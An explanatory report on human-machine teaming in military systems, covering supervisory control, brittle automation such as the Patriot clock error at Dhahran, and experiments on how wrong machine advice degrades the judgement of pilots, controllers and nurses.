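# Human-machine teaming in military systems: what happens when brittle automation fails

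## What is a human-machine team, and why study it as one system?

A human-machine team is a group of people and automated systems that depend on each other to complete a task. Armed forces use such teams to watch airspace, find targets, plan operations and run uncrewed vehicles. Much of this automation is brittle, meaning that it performs well in ordinary conditions but can fail sharply, often without warning, in unusual or ambiguous ones. Human factors research, which studies how people work with equipment and with one another, treats such a failure as a problem for the whole team, which succeeds if the people and the machine together still reach the right result.

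When radar detects an unidentified aircraft, software in an air-defence missile control station joins the successive radar returns into a track, a moving symbol with a speed, height and heading. The software compares the track with stored profiles, checks whether the aircraft has answered an electronic identification signal, and labels it friendly, hostile or unknown. The crew add information from outside the radar, such as a flight schedule, a radio call from a neighbouring unit, or news that a damaged friendly aircraft is returning with broken identification equipment. An authorised officer, in the station or at a higher headquarters, then permits or forbids fire. Nobody in the station can see the aircraft, so the crew depend on the software to show them where it is and how it is moving, but the software has no access to the radio call.

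Engineers call this arrangement supervisory control. The machine runs the process while a person sets goals, monitors and can intervene. *Human-AI Teaming Methods and Models*, a chapter by a National Academies expert committee advising the US military, traces the term to a 1934 description of how workers in a production team divided their functions.

Supervision can mean two different jobs. A person "in the loop" must approve an action before the machine takes it, while a person "on the loop" can only stop it. If the supervisor does nothing, perhaps because he is busy with another track or undecided, a missile that needs approval stays on the launcher, but one subject only to a veto is fired. Some weapons, including the US Patriot missile system, can operate either way.

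*Task partitioning effects in semi-automated human-machine system performance* (2014) compared manual control with partial and full automation. Under partial automation, the computer located and identified the target, and the pilot controlled weapon release. Pilots made the largest tracking errors under manual control, but they responded faster on a monitoring task with partial automation than with full automation. The experimenters concluded that pilots should keep the final decision to release a weapon. One experiment cannot settle that question for every weapon, but the experimenters based their conclusion on measured performance rather than on law or ethics, the usual grounds in public argument.

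Air defence is the oldest and fastest of the main military forms of teaming. In target recognition, software marks possible vehicles or people in imagery and an analyst confirms or rejects them. Planning aids propose routes, schedules or pairings of weapons with targets, which staff officers amend. Uncrewed aircraft, boats and ground vehicles steer themselves between points while an operator sets the task for one or several of them. Language-model tools, the newest form, generate summaries, answers and draft plans from text for staff to check. *Advancing Human-Machine Teaming*, a survey by Chen, Yoon and colleagues (2025), distinguishes teaming from human-machine interaction, which covers any exchange through an interface. Teaming adds a shared objective and, in the survey's classification, a high level of collaboration.

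Armed forces have several reasons to want human-machine teams. Rickli, Mantellassi and Ladetto (2024), in *What, Why and When?*, a study for the Swiss defence ministry's technology centre, cite a 2023 estimate that Ukraine was losing more than 10,000 drones a month. Cheap uncrewed systems can replace such losses and keep soldiers out of the most dangerous places. More autonomy lets those systems keep working when communications fail, speeds up data analysis, and relieves operators who would otherwise have to steer many machines at once. The study gives two reasons for keeping people involved: many governments and citizens have not accepted machines that kill without a human decision, and AI-enabled systems remain brittle. So part of the person's job from the start is to cover for the machine's failures, and whether anyone can do that depends a good deal on how the person and the machine share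 the work.

### From Fitts's list to the stages of automation

The classic division of work between people and machines comes from *Human Engineering for an Effective Air-Navigation and Traffic-Control System* (Fitts, Henneman and colleagues, 1951), which planned research for a future American air traffic control system. It listed eleven statements about what people and machines each do better. According to the list, people were better at detecting faint sights and sounds, perceiving patterns, improvising, recalling relevant facts from long ago, reasoning inductively and exercising judgement. Machines were better at responding quickly, applying force smoothly, doing repetitive work, storing information briefly and then erasing it, deducing and calculating, and doing many things at once.

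Fitts and his co-authors were more careful than their list suggests when it is read literally, as a rule for giving each function to whichever party performs it better. They warned that they could not foresee what machines would one day do. In the report's foreword, Morris Viteles, who chaired the sponsoring committee, said it was open to dispute whether people are extremely poor monitors of machines and whether machines should therefore do the monitoring. He thought research could settle the matter. The difficulty persists in supervisory control, which assigns that monitoring to the person.

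Half a century later Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, replaced the single choice between person and machine with four. They divided a task into stages, and a designer can automate each stage to a different level:

- information acquisition, in which the radar detects the aircraft and maintains the track;
- information analysis, in which the software estimates what the aircraft is and where it is going;
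- decision selection, in which someone or something chooses whether to engage;
- action implementation, in which the missile is launched and guided.

A station might automate the first two stages almost completely and leave the decision to the crew. Another might also recommend an engagement or carry it out. Both could be called "automated", but they differ greatly in their degree of automation, meaning how much of the work the machine does, from gathering information to acting. Parasuraman and his colleagues also proposed that designers judge each choice by its effects on people: their mental workload, their grasp of the situation, their complacency and the decay of their skills. They put these effects first because automation, in their words, "does not merely supplant but changes human activity". Reliability and the consequences of a wrong action were secondary criteria.

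### The joint cognitive system

A different school had started from that idea nearly twenty years earlier. In the early 1980s, Erik Hollnagel and David Woods proposed that designers should treat person and machine as a joint cognitive system, a single unit that perceives, decides and acts, and judge it by its combined performance. Their founding paper, *Cognitive systems engineering* (reprinted as Hollnagel and Woods, 1999), contrasted this approach with earlier studies of people and machines, which had worked mainly at the physical and physiological level. The field's name has caused confusion ever since because, as *Engineering Cognitive Systems* (2017) recounts, it can mean either systems engineering with some psychology added or the engineering of cognitive systems. Hollnagel and Woods meant the second, and they counted the person as part of the system.

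Woods (1985), in *Cognitive Technologies*, illustrates the argument with an imagined computer consultant of the kind then popular in medicine and industry. Its designers concentrate on building a machine that is usually right. The machine asks the user for data, then offers a solution, perhaps with a justification, which the user accepts or overrides. This gives the user a new job, gathering data for the machine and catching its bad answers, even though the machine has in theory taken over the hard part and left the user with less to do.

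Woods thought this was a poor job for the user. The user is responsible for the outcome and has the authority to override the machine, but in practice can only accept or reject its answer. He called this a double bind. If the consequences of wrongly overriding the machine are too serious for the user, the user stops overriding it, whatever the circumstances. Otherwise, the user finds reasons to distrust the machine and always rejects its answers. Filtering out bad answers also takes expertise, which people acquire by doing the work that the machine now does. Woods quoted a complaint about an automated circuit design program that placed all but five of the wires. The engineer who had to finish did not know why the program had placed the others as it had, and so had to rethink the whole problem.

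He also had a more formal reason to reject the idea that a team's performance is the sum of its parts. He and the psychologist Robert Sorkin modelled an automated alarm and a human monitor as two decision makers in series. The machine flags an event, and the person uses the flag and other evidence to decide whether the event is real. In such models, the machine's sensitivity, which is its ability to tell real events from false ones, is separate from its criterion, which is how much evidence it needs before it raises a flag.

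A hypothetical example shows how changing only the threshold at which software flags a track as hostile can change the person's task. Suppose that 100 of every 10,000 tracks are hostile, and that the software flags 95 per cent of hostile tracks and 5 per cent of harmless ones. It will flag 95 hostile tracks and 495 harmless ones, so about one flag in six is real. Suppose the designers then lower the threshold to reduce misses. With the same sensitivity, the software might flag 99 per cent of hostile tracks and 17 per cent of harmless ones. It would catch four more hostile aircraft but produce 1,683 false flags, so only about one flag in eighteen would be real. The machine has improved if it is judged separately from the crew and only by its misses, but the crew have three times as many flags to examine and much less reason to believe any one of them.

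Sorkin and Woods found that the joint system could do considerably better or worse than the machine alone, depending mainly on the machine's criterion and on the person's workload and monitoring strategy. Woods concluded that a machine's output serves better as evidence for the person to weigh than as a solution to accept or reject. The case for studying the joint system still rested mostly on analysis. The machine consultant he described was hypothetical, and he admitted that researchers in 1985 knew very little about how well people filter another decision maker's answers.

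### What joint activity requires

If the team is treated as one system, designers need an account of what makes a team work. *Ten Challenges for Making Automation a Team Player in Joint Human-Agent Activity* (Klein, Woods, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2004) bases its account on research into how people coordinate. It starts from a "Basic Compact", a usually unspoken agreement to work together, repair misunderstandings, and give notice before dropping out. Three working requirements depend on this agreement.

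Mutual predictability means that each party can anticipate the others' actions well enough to plan its own. Human teams achieve this through long practice together, or through fixed procedures where staff change often. A machine that adapts to its operator or to the situation may perform better but be harder to predict, and the operator may respond by refusing to adapt to it. Klein and his co-authors gave the example of airline pilots, who sometimes wondered what their highly automated flight management systems were doing, why, and what they would do next.

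Common ground is the knowledge, beliefs and assumptions that the parties share and keep up to date. The National Academies' *Machine and Network Elements of Team Decision Making* includes what the parties already knew about each other, such as their training and habits. Common ground is easy to lose, even among people with good equipment. During an Army exercise that the *Ten Challenges* group observed, a critical event appeared on the large shared display. The display didn't show who had noticed the event, so the brigade commander had to telephone one of his staff to find out whether he had seen it. MITRE's *Quenching Thirst for Human-Machine Teaming Guidance*, written for people who design such systems, lists common ground first among its themes for interviews with practitioners.

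The last requirement is directability, the ability of team members to redirect one another as conditions and priorities change. Directing a machine takes more than an off switch, and Klein and colleagues favoured explicit policies, which let an operator tighten the limits on what a system may do in a given situation without rewriting its code. Christoffersen and Woods (2002), in *How to make automated systems team players*, had earlier reduced the requirements to two properties that designers must build in from the start, observability and directability. Directability depends on observability because an operator who cannot see what the machine is about to do cannot know when to redirect it.

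One of their aviation examples shows all of this going wrong at once. Ice forms on one wing and the aircraft begins to pull to one side. The automation compensates without alerting the crew until it nears the limit of its authority, so they take over late and unprepared. A human co-pilot would probably have said earlier that the controls felt heavy. The usual engineering remedy is an alarm at a fixed threshold, but it does not adjust for context and tends to go off too early or too late.

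### Is the machine a teammate?

Klein and his co-authors wrote in 2004 that no automation "today or on the horizon" could enter fully into the kind of compact that people make. They thought future systems might at best join a team as a young child or a novice does, literal-minded and poor at anticipating.

Some researchers would therefore drop the word. The National Academies committee on human-AI teaming reports the objection of the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman, who asks whether designers can deliver the perfect teammate the word implies, or whether it will mislead and disappoint users. He prefers "supertools", "tele-bots" or "active appliances", which make clear that the machine serves human goals and that people stay in control. In his preface to the study he wrote with Rickli and colleagues, Quentin Ladetto writes that a team ordinarily implies solidarity among its members, and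 that "use" might be the more honest word for what a soldier does with a machine.

The committee granted that current AI systems fall well short of what an effective teammate needs, but kept the word because of the role these systems play. A rifle, a helmet or a map helps a soldier but has no role that must adjust to what the soldier does next. When a system acts with some independence, and its actions and the crew's depend on each other, the crew has to coordinate with it, and the need for coordination grows as the system becomes more capable. The committee also observed that armed forces have long worked with dogs and other animals without supposing that a search dog does its job as a person would. On this view, calling a machine part of a team does not imply that it is equal to the people in ability, authority or responsibility.

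This is a convincing reason to study interdependence, but a weaker answer to Shneiderman, who worries about what the word leads users to expect. A careful definition in a research report will not reach most users. "Human-machine team" can describe the working arrangement without implying that the machine has loyalty or understanding, but "teammate" invites that assumption, and a crew who accept it may believe the machine when they should not.

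Researchers have separate terms for what can go wrong at that point. Trust is an attitude, the operator's willingness to depend on the machine. Calibrated trust rises and falls with the machine's reliability in the situation at hand. Reliance is what the operator does with the machine's output. It can differ from trust, since an officer who does not trust a label may still act on it because she has four seconds and no other information. Situation awareness means perceiving what is happening, understanding it and anticipating what comes next. Automation bias is following a machine's wrong advice, or missing a problem it did not flag, despite available evidence to the contrary. An officer follows wrong advice if he accepts the label "hostile" while the flight schedule in front of him lists an airliner at that height and on that heading. He misses an unflagged problem if he overlooks an attacker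 because the software labelled it friendly, even though the next unit has already radioed a warning.

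## Why does automation fail abruptly outside the conditions it was built for?

The software is most likely to produce a wrong label outside its competence envelope, the range of conditions in which an automated system performs as intended. Designers set some of the envelope's limits on purpose, such as the maximum target speed the radar must be able to track. Other limits come from assumptions that nobody wrote down.

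A brittle system often collapses at its limit without warning. Some other systems get gradually worse as they approach a limit. A radio link, for example, grows noisier with distance, and the operator hears the noise and turns back. Woods (2018), in *Resilience as Graceful Extensibility to Overcome Brittleness*, compares brittle collapse to the way some materials break under stress. He adds that the limit may be sharp or blurred, that it can move, and that the people responsible for a system easily become overconfident about where it is.

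An error can also grow gradually and still cause an abrupt failure. On 25 February 1991, a Patriot battery at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia did not engage an incoming Iraqi Scud missile, which hit a barracks and killed 28 American soldiers. *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), a report by the US Congress's audit office, GAO, traced the failure to the way the battery's computer handled time. After the radar detects an object, the software predicts where it should appear next and examines only a small area of sky around that point, called the range gate. The prediction required converting the clock's count of tenths of a second into a decimal number, which the computer's 24-bit registers could not hold exactly. The resulting error grew from about three thousandths of a second after one hour to a third of a second after 100 hours. For a missile flying at five times the speed of sound, that shifted the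 gate by 55 metres after 8 hours, 137 metres after 20 and 687 metres after 100.

As Patriot's clock error grew, the Scud would have drifted from the centre of the gate, but for most of the first 20 hours the radar could still have found it. GAO extrapolated that at about 20 hours the missile would fall outside the gate and the system would stop tracking it. The battery at Dhahran had been running for more than 100 hours. Patriot's designers had built it to defend Europe against aircraft and cruise missiles flying at up to twice the speed of sound, and to move after a few hours in one place, and under those conditions the clock error was too small to matter.

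### How a system leaves its envelope

The Dhahran software made no provision for long running times, and programmers could correct it once they knew of the problem. Larger sets of rules have more gaps. The expert systems of the 1980s encoded specialists' knowledge of a narrow field, often as if-then rules. Jan Maarten Schraagen, a Dutch human factors researcher, writes in his introduction to *Responsible Use of AI in Military Systems*, a 2024 collection he edited, that these systems performed well only within their narrow scope and only with human experts available to handle what the designers had not foreseen. In a 1987 study of fault diagnosis, technicians using one such system had to fill in vague instructions, infer the program's goal, and recover from errors that had sent it off course.

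The computer scientist David Parnas thought the problem would be worse in war. In 1985 he resigned from a panel advising on computing for the US "Star Wars" missile defence programme. He argued that nobody could write precise requirements for a battle whose circumstances were certain to change, and that the software would still have to work the first time it was used.

When designers omit a case, the software usually still produces an answer, because the sensor data fit some category they did include. Schraagen's *Bounded Autonomy*, the closing chapter of the same collection, describes the Phalanx and Goalkeeper guns that defend warships against missiles. They engage objects whose speed and angle of approach match preset limits, and will destroy them even if they are friendly. This can happen when the measurements are accurate and the rule works as written, because speed and angle do not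 reveal whose aircraft it is. John Hawley, a US Army psychologist who studied Patriot, called its algorithms brittle.

An image classifier learns to distinguish a tank from a lorry by training on labelled pictures, not by following a rule its designers wrote, so the conditions it can handle depend on which pictures it learned from. Jatho and Kroll (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence*, an essay for the US Naval Institute, noted that a model trained to cope with one kind of image distortion, such as rain on the lens, could match or beat people on that distortion, but the training did not improve its performance on any other, such as electrical noise in the video feed. Models also lost accuracy on new pictures from the same source as their training pictures, while people did not. The research they cited dates from 2018 to 2020 and is weak evidence of error rates today, but classifiers still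 depend on the examples they learn from.

Collecting more examples helps less than one might expect. *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, an essay on self-driving cars, points out that any given rare event is unlikely to be in the training data, but there are so many kinds of rare event that their combined risk is large. Familiar objects can also appear in new combinations. For example, a classifier trained on tanks in fields and lorries under camouflage nets might have to identify a tank under a net on the back of a lorry.

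An enemy looks for such gaps deliberately. Schraagen cites a 2016 demonstration that small changes to an image can fool a neural network, the kind of program behind modern classifiers. Jatho and Kroll mention research suggesting that this weakness may be unavoidable with these methods. Combining cameras with other sensors makes deception harder because a disguise must work on all of them. But an enemy can deceive each sensor, and in their account the number of possible deceptions grows faster with each added sensor than the number of valid inputs. They leave open whether extra sensors help on balance. Unlike bad weather, an enemy who finds a trick that works will use it again.

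Out-of-date inputs can cause failure even when a system encounters nothing unfamiliar. In July 1988 the cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner. According to Jatho and Kroll, the ship's Aegis combat system had reassigned the airliner's tracking identifier to a distant fighter. When someone asked about the airliner using its old identifier, an operator correctly reported that the fighter now assigned to it was descending, and this answer contributed to the decision to fire.

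### Why there is often no warning

Suppose a classifier scores each image against four labels (tank, lorry, gun and bus) and reports the label with the highest score. The scores show only how well each label fits compared with the others, not whether any of them is right. If the camera points at a combine harvester, the classifier will still report one of the four, perhaps with a high score. Jatho and Kroll call the result "knowledgeless, baseless guidance". Designers can add a check for unfamiliar images, but they can only tune it on the unfamiliar images they have thought of.

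Rule-based software can be just as uninformative. Patriot's range gate filtered out radar returns from outside its area, so the data that would have exposed the clock error never reached the tracking calculation. A misplaced gate therefore gave the same result as an empty sky. The system had no internal data recorder, and US commanders declined to attach portable ones because they feared a recorder might shut the system down. Israeli commanders used them, and their recordings revealed the drift two weeks before the Dhahran attack.

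A useful warning needs both calibration and discrimination, which *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) measures separately. Calibration means that stated confidence matches the success rate, so answers given with 80 per cent confidence are right 80 per cent of the time. Discrimination means that confidence is higher for right answers than for wrong ones. A system that is right in 80 per cent of cases and always reports 80 per cent confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence does not help identify the errors. Good calibration on familiar cases does not guarantee good calibration on unfamiliar ones, because the evidence for it came from the familiar cases.

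### Rules, classifiers and language models

The three kinds of system differ in how easily people can find the boundary and move it. With written rules, an engineer can trace a failure to a particular line of code. The Patriot office received the Israeli data on 11 February 1991 and released corrected software five days later. An image classifier has no such line, so its developers have to collect new examples and retrain it, and they cannot be sure what else the retraining has changed.

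Current language models work in a much wider range of conditions than either. They can summarise a report in an unexpected format or answer a question nobody planned for, where an expert system would have no applicable rule. The limits of that range are correspondingly hard to find, because they can depend on the wording of a request, and a model may succeed at a task on one attempt and fail on the next.

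Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models as agents, which carry out tasks in several steps using software tools. To measure robustness, they reworded the instructions, changed details such as date formats, or made the tools fail, and divided the accuracy under each change by the ordinary accuracy. An agent that normally completes 80 per cent of tasks but only 60 per cent after rewording scores 0.75. To measure consistency, they ran each task repeatedly and computed (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the share of runs that succeed. An agent scores 1 on a task if it always succeeds or always fails, 0.64 if it succeeds nine times in ten, and zero if it succeeds half the time.

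Across two years of model releases, accuracy rose much faster than reliability, a measure that combined consistency, robustness and the quality of the agents' confidence estimates. The leading developers' models had similar reliability scores, so the problem was not limited to one company. The researchers said consistency and predictability most needed improvement. A crew deciding when to check an answer would also depend most on these two properties.

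Newer models can make fewer mistakes in unfamiliar conditions even if they are just as sensitive to the change. For example, if ordinary accuracy rises from 80 to 95 per cent and the robustness score stays at 0.9, accuracy under changed conditions rises from 72 to about 86 per cent. The study also excluded adversarial attacks, so it did not test whether models have become harder to deceive. Models released since the study may do better.

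### What a test score can hide

In 2021 General Mike Murray, then head of the US Army's modernisation command, discussed a rule that might require a tank gunner to identify 90 per cent of vehicles on flash cards. He had no doubt that an algorithm with the right training data would beat that. Jatho and Kroll objected that flash cards test only part of the gunner's task, and asked what a crew would do if the machine scored 98 per cent and a trained person 88.

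A machine's test score depends heavily on the choice of test cases. Suppose a machine is right in 98 per cent of cases inside the conditions it was built for and 40 per cent of cases outside them. If 1 per cent of test cases lie outside, it scores 0.99 × 98 + 0.01 × 40, or 97.4 per cent. If 30 per cent of wartime cases lie outside, it scores 0.70 × 98 + 0.30 × 40, or 80.6 per cent. A second machine that is equally good inside those conditions but right in 90 per cent of cases outside them would score 97.9 per cent in the test and 95.6 per cent in wartime.

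| Accuracy outside the envelope | Test score (1% of cases outside) | Wartime score (30% outside) |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 97.4% | 80.6% |
| 90% | 97.9% | 95.6% |

In a test of 1,000 cases, only ten would lie outside the envelope, and the two machines would differ by about five answers. A buyer could easily put that down to chance and choose the brittle machine because it was cheaper. In war the difference would be 15 percentage points. A person who stayed at 88 per cent everywhere, which is a generous assumption, would outperform the brittle machine once more than about 17 per cent of cases lay outside its envelope. Unfamiliar cases also tend to come together, so accuracy could at times fall well below the wartime average. A unit facing a new kind of decoy might see 40 per cent accuracy all day.

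These numbers are invented, and nobody can know the wartime share in advance. But *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) reports that in real evaluations, rankings of AI agents vary with the sample of tasks and the balance of easy and hard ones. It also reports that most agent failures are harmless and a few are catastrophic, and that average accuracy hides this difference.

Woods had made the general point in a 2016 article, crediting the control theorist John Doyle. He wrote that modern simulation and prototyping tools make it "relatively easy to demonstrate almost anything" if conditions are ideal enough. A working system must be robust enough to close the gap between the demonstration and real use. Woods called this Doyle's catch. Schraagen applied it to self-driving cars, which companies had tested mostly in sunny California and Arizona, and argued that the gap between peacetime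 trials and war could be wider still. A successful demonstration is weak evidence of how a system will perform in conditions the demonstration left out, though the system may still work in them.

### Does war destroy the data that AI needs?

Jon Lindsay, an international relations scholar, gives a reason to expect a large share of wartime cases to be unfamiliar. In his chapter of *Responsible Use of AI in Military Systems*, he treats current AI as automated prediction, which fills in missing information from patterns in past data. Prediction is useful only with good data and judgement, by which he means deciding what to predict, which outcomes matter and what to do about them. Commercial AI has both because companies operate within stable institutions. They share technical standards, face similar transactions millions of times, and can settle what counts as success.

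Lindsay argues that war removes those conditions. It is rare and uncertain, and governments and commands disagree about aims and legitimate targets. The enemy also has reason to corrupt the data and to shift the fighting to places and forms the AI wasn't trained for. Lindsay calls AI "an economic product of peace" and expects it to work best in logistics, personnel and other military tasks that resemble civilian ones. He had developed the argument in *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* (2023). He concedes, however, that military doctrine breaks fighting down into repeatable situations, which can generate training data for well-defined combat tasks.

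The war in Ukraine has produced data for recognising vehicles from a drone on a scale that peacetime exercises could hardly match. In March, Ukraine's government opened its battlefield data to allies who want to train drone software, according to Reuters' *Ukraine opens battlefield data access to allies' AI models* (2026). The collection holds millions of labelled images and video clips from tens of thousands of combat flights, and Euromaidan Press' *AI data for autonomous drone development* (2026) describes it as continuously updated. Rozouvan reports in *UK considering using Ukraine's Avengers Labs data for target identification* (2026) that Britain signed an agreement in August for access to a Ukrainian database and is considering using it for target identification.

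This counts against the claim that war destroys data, but less against the rest of Lindsay's argument. The images come from one war, with its own terrain, equipment and camera angles, and a British force fighting elsewhere might meet many cases they don't cover. Frequent updates help only until the enemy next changes its vehicles or disguises. Labelling a tank in a picture also doesn't settle whether a commander should attack it. The news reports give no accuracy figures from combat, so they are evidence that data is plentiful, but not yet that the systems are robust. A narrower version of Lindsay's claim still holds. Armies can get the data for a combat task that recurs often enough, but they have to keep collecting it because the enemy keeps changing the task.

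### Stretching past the boundary

More data can widen the range of conditions a system can handle, but Woods argues that this range always has limits because resources are finite and conditions keep changing. He calls the opposite of brittleness "graceful extensibility", the ability to stretch performance beyond those limits when a surprise occurs by bringing in new resources, responses and priorities. For example, hospital emergency staff change how they work after a mass-casualty accident so they can handle far more patients than usual.

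The danger sign in Woods's theory is saturation, which occurs when current demands have used up a system's room for manoeuvre. A missile crew may be handling a dozen tracks correctly and still have no capacity for a thirteenth that the software has mislabelled. Woods describes three ways in which systems break down. In decompensation, responses cannot keep up as problems multiply, as with the automation that compensated for the iced wing. In the second, groups pursue local goals that defeat one another. In the third, people keep using an old approach while evidence builds up against it.

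Woods draws mainly on case studies, and his definitions are partly circular, since he defines brittleness as too little graceful extensibility and graceful extensibility as the opposite of brittleness. The theory does not quantify how close a particular battery is to collapse, but it does draw attention to the people around the machine, who often compensate for its limits so well that their superiors do not notice those limits.

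The Army's response to the Israeli data fits his third pattern. GAO found that officials thought the Israeli experience was atypical and assumed that other users did not run Patriot for eight hours or more at a time. They corrected the software but did not work out how long a battery could run safely without the correction. On 21 February they warned users about "very long run times" without saying how long that was. The new software reached Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the attack. The crew could have cleared the error by restarting the system every few hours, which took 60 to 90 seconds, but nobody had told them that 20 hours was too long.

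## What happens to people's judgement when the machine's advice is wrong?

*Brittleness in the design of cooperative problem-solving systems* (Smith, McCoy and Layton, 1997) describes a person in the loop as the typical "safety valve" for brittle software. This safeguard works only if people who see bad advice can still judge the case about as well as they would have without it. Researchers test this by giving people advice that is sometimes wrong and comparing their decisions with those of people who work unaided. In several experiments, people given wrong advice did worse than people given none.

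### Airline pilots and a poor route

Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994), in *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning*, asked 30 airline pilots to reroute simulated flights heading into bad weather. The pilots averaged 9,300 hours of commercial flying. Each could call up maps of the current weather and a one-hour forecast, and the software calculated the fuel use and arrival time of any route. Ten pilots had to draw their routes themselves, one navigation point at a time. Another ten could also tell the software how much turbulence and rain they would accept, and it would find the shortest route within those limits. The remaining ten had all these tools, and the software also proposed a route as soon as it detected a problem.

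The software treated the weather forecast as certain, so for a flight from Cheyenne, Wyoming, to San Antonio, Texas, it proposed an eastern route between two large thunderstorms. Summer storms in Texas change quickly, and these two might have merged across the aircraft's path. The experimenters picked this case because they considered the proposal poor, and they expected some pilots to accept it because the software had offered it first.

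In *An Empirical Evaluation of Graphical Interfaces to Support Flight Planning*, a NASA report on the same experiment, Smith, McCoy and colleagues found that one of the three designs caused four times as many pilots to accept a poor change of route. With only ten pilots per design, that could mean four pilots against one, or eight against two, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

On a flight from Oakland to Joliet, near Chicago, the software's advice was good. The pilots could pass north or south of a line of storms. The southern storm looked smaller on the radar, but the southern route had headwinds. Of the 20 pilots who could get a route from the software, 19 went north. Four of the ten who drew their own routes went south, which used about 3 per cent more fuel and took about eight minutes longer. Three pilots in that group had never opened the wind map. Unaided pilots overlook things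 too, so a fair test of an aid has to count the mistakes it prevents as well as the ones it causes.

### Finding and identifying targets

In *Effects of Imperfect Automation on Decision Making in a Simulated Command and Control Task* (Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman, 2007), 18 participants had to choose which friendly unit should engage which enemy target. One aid only listed the possible pairings with the relevant distances. Of three others, one ranked the pairings, one offered the best few, and one recommended a single pairing. The aids were right either 60 or 80 per cent of the time.

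Correct advice made decisions faster. When a usually reliable aid made a mistake, accuracy fell further if the aid ranked or recommended pairings than if it only supplied information. When the aid was right only 60 per cent of the time, its mistakes did harm whether it gave recommendations or only information. In terms of the four-stage model that Parasuraman helped devise, automating the choice was riskier than automating the information behind it, at least when the aid was fairly reliable.

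Trained professionals showed a similar loss in Rovira and Parasuraman (2007), *Effects of Imperfect Automation Support on Air Traffic Controller (ATCO) Performance*. With reliable automation, air traffic controllers did better at their main task, detecting conflicts between aircraft, and did it sooner than they did by hand. With imperfect automation, their performance on that task fell significantly. The automation's missed conflicts seemed to do more harm than its false alarms, but the difference was only a marginal trend.

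People can also make mistakes by ignoring good advice. Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues (2003), in *The Role of Trust in Automation Reliance*, showed students pictures of Fort Sill, a US Army post in Oklahoma, and asked whether each contained a camouflaged soldier. An automated detector also gave an answer. The students trusted it at first, but after seeing it make mistakes they distrusted even a reliable detector. When the experimenters explained why the detector might make mistakes, the students trusted it and relied on it more, even when that trust was unwarranted.

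Wang, Jamieson and Hollands (2009), in *Trust and Reliance on an Automated Combat Identification System*, studied a device meant to prevent fratricide, or mistaken attacks on one's own or allied forces. Like the identification check in air defence, it queries a possible target electronically and reports a friend if it gets an answer. Otherwise it reports "unknown", which could mean an enemy, a civilian, or a friend whose transponder has failed. Twenty-four participants used simulated versions that differed in reliability, and half the participants knew how reliable each version was. Those who knew were better at adjusting how much evidence they needed before treating a target as hostile.

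These laboratory tasks used small groups and simple displays, and no lives were at stake. They isolate the effect of advice well, but the effect could be much larger or smaller in a real command post.

### A hospital experiment with 462 participants

One of the largest recent experiments concerned hospital patients. Dane Morey, Michael Rayo and David Woods, who helped found the study of joint cognitive systems, published it in *npj Digital Medicine* in June 2025. The participants were 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses. Most of the students were undergraduates with varying amounts of clinical training, according to Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025).

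Each participant reviewed ten past intensive-care cases as if monitoring the patients remotely. A display always showed the patient's details, vital signs and laboratory results. For some cases, it also showed an AI prediction of how likely the patient was to need emergency care, AI annotations that highlighted relevant data, or both. Participants rated their concern for each patient on a ten-point scale. Good performance meant high concern for patients who were heading for an emergency and low concern for the others.

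In *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (AI Frontiers, 2025), the researchers report that participants did 53 to 67 per cent better with the most accurate AI predictions than without AI, and 96 to 120 per cent worse with the most misleading ones. Annotations made no significant difference when a prediction was also present.

A loss can exceed 100 per cent because the researchers expressed each change in concern as a share of a baseline gap. This gap was the difference between participants' ratings of emergency and non-emergency patients without AI. If unaided participants rated emergencies three points higher on average, a loss of 100 per cent would be a three-point shift in the wrong direction, enough to make an emergency look like an ordinary case. At 120 per cent, the emergency would look less worrying than an ordinary case.

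Both ranges describe extremes, so an algorithm that is seldom badly wrong could still improve nurses' judgement on average. The algorithm did poorly on some cases that nurses found easy without it, and the two appeared to have complementary strengths that ought to have made them a good team. But when the algorithm gave misleading predictions on those cases, the nurses consistently mistook emergencies for non-emergencies and the reverse.

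A missile crew's task is similar in that the crew must pick out the few urgent cases from many harmless ones, using data about something it cannot see and advice from software. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a confident but wrong label can mislead trained people who would otherwise judge correctly. It also had far more participants than the military laboratory studies.

The nursing study is much weaker evidence of how often, or how badly, a crew would go wrong, so its figure of 120 per cent is not a reliable estimate for a Patriot battery. The nurses worked on historical cases, and nobody was trying to deceive them. They also worked alone, while a crew member has colleagues, procedures and a radio. Colleagues might catch the error, or they might all accept the same label because they are looking at the same screen. Most participants were students, although the analysis accounted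 for differences in clinical experience.

### Did people stop checking?

Philip Smith, one of the researchers who ran the pilot experiment, and his co-authors argued that a machine's advice changes what people notice, what they recall and which possibilities they consider. In their view, someone can therefore work hard, look at the relevant data and still reach the wrong answer. They thought it was too simple to explain the harm by saying that people assume the machine is right and stop checking its answers. Layton and his co-authors called "overreliant" and "overtrusting" "rather shallow labels", because the words do not explain how a design affects the user's thinking.

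The right remedy depends on why an officer accepts the software's wrong label. If he has stopped checking the labels, his commander can order him to check them or give him fewer other tasks. If the label has changed what he sees when he checks, that order will achieve little, and designers may have to change when or how the software shows the label.

The pilots' behaviour on a flight from Portland, Oregon, supports Smith's account. All 30 decided to pass north of a line of thunderstorms. Eighteen of the 20 pilots who could get a route from the software took the one it suggested, which passed fairly close to the storms. Only two of the ten who drew their own routes chose that route, and six stayed farther north.

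Layton and colleagues traced this difference to one moment in the task. Pilots who were drawing a route zoomed in on the map to choose the next leg at a certain navigation point. They then saw how close the shorter leg came to the forecast storm, and began to wonder whether the forecast might be wrong. Most pilots with a ready-made route looked at it on a map of the whole country, where it seemed to clear the storms comfortably. Both routes were reasonable that day, so neither group had made a mistake, but most of the pilots with ready-made routes had not considered the danger that the storm might not follow the forecast.

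The experimenters had predicted that automatic proposals would make pilots think less about uncertain forecasts, but they did not expect any effect on the Portland flight. They admitted that they had overlooked the uncertainty in that case, much as the pilots had.

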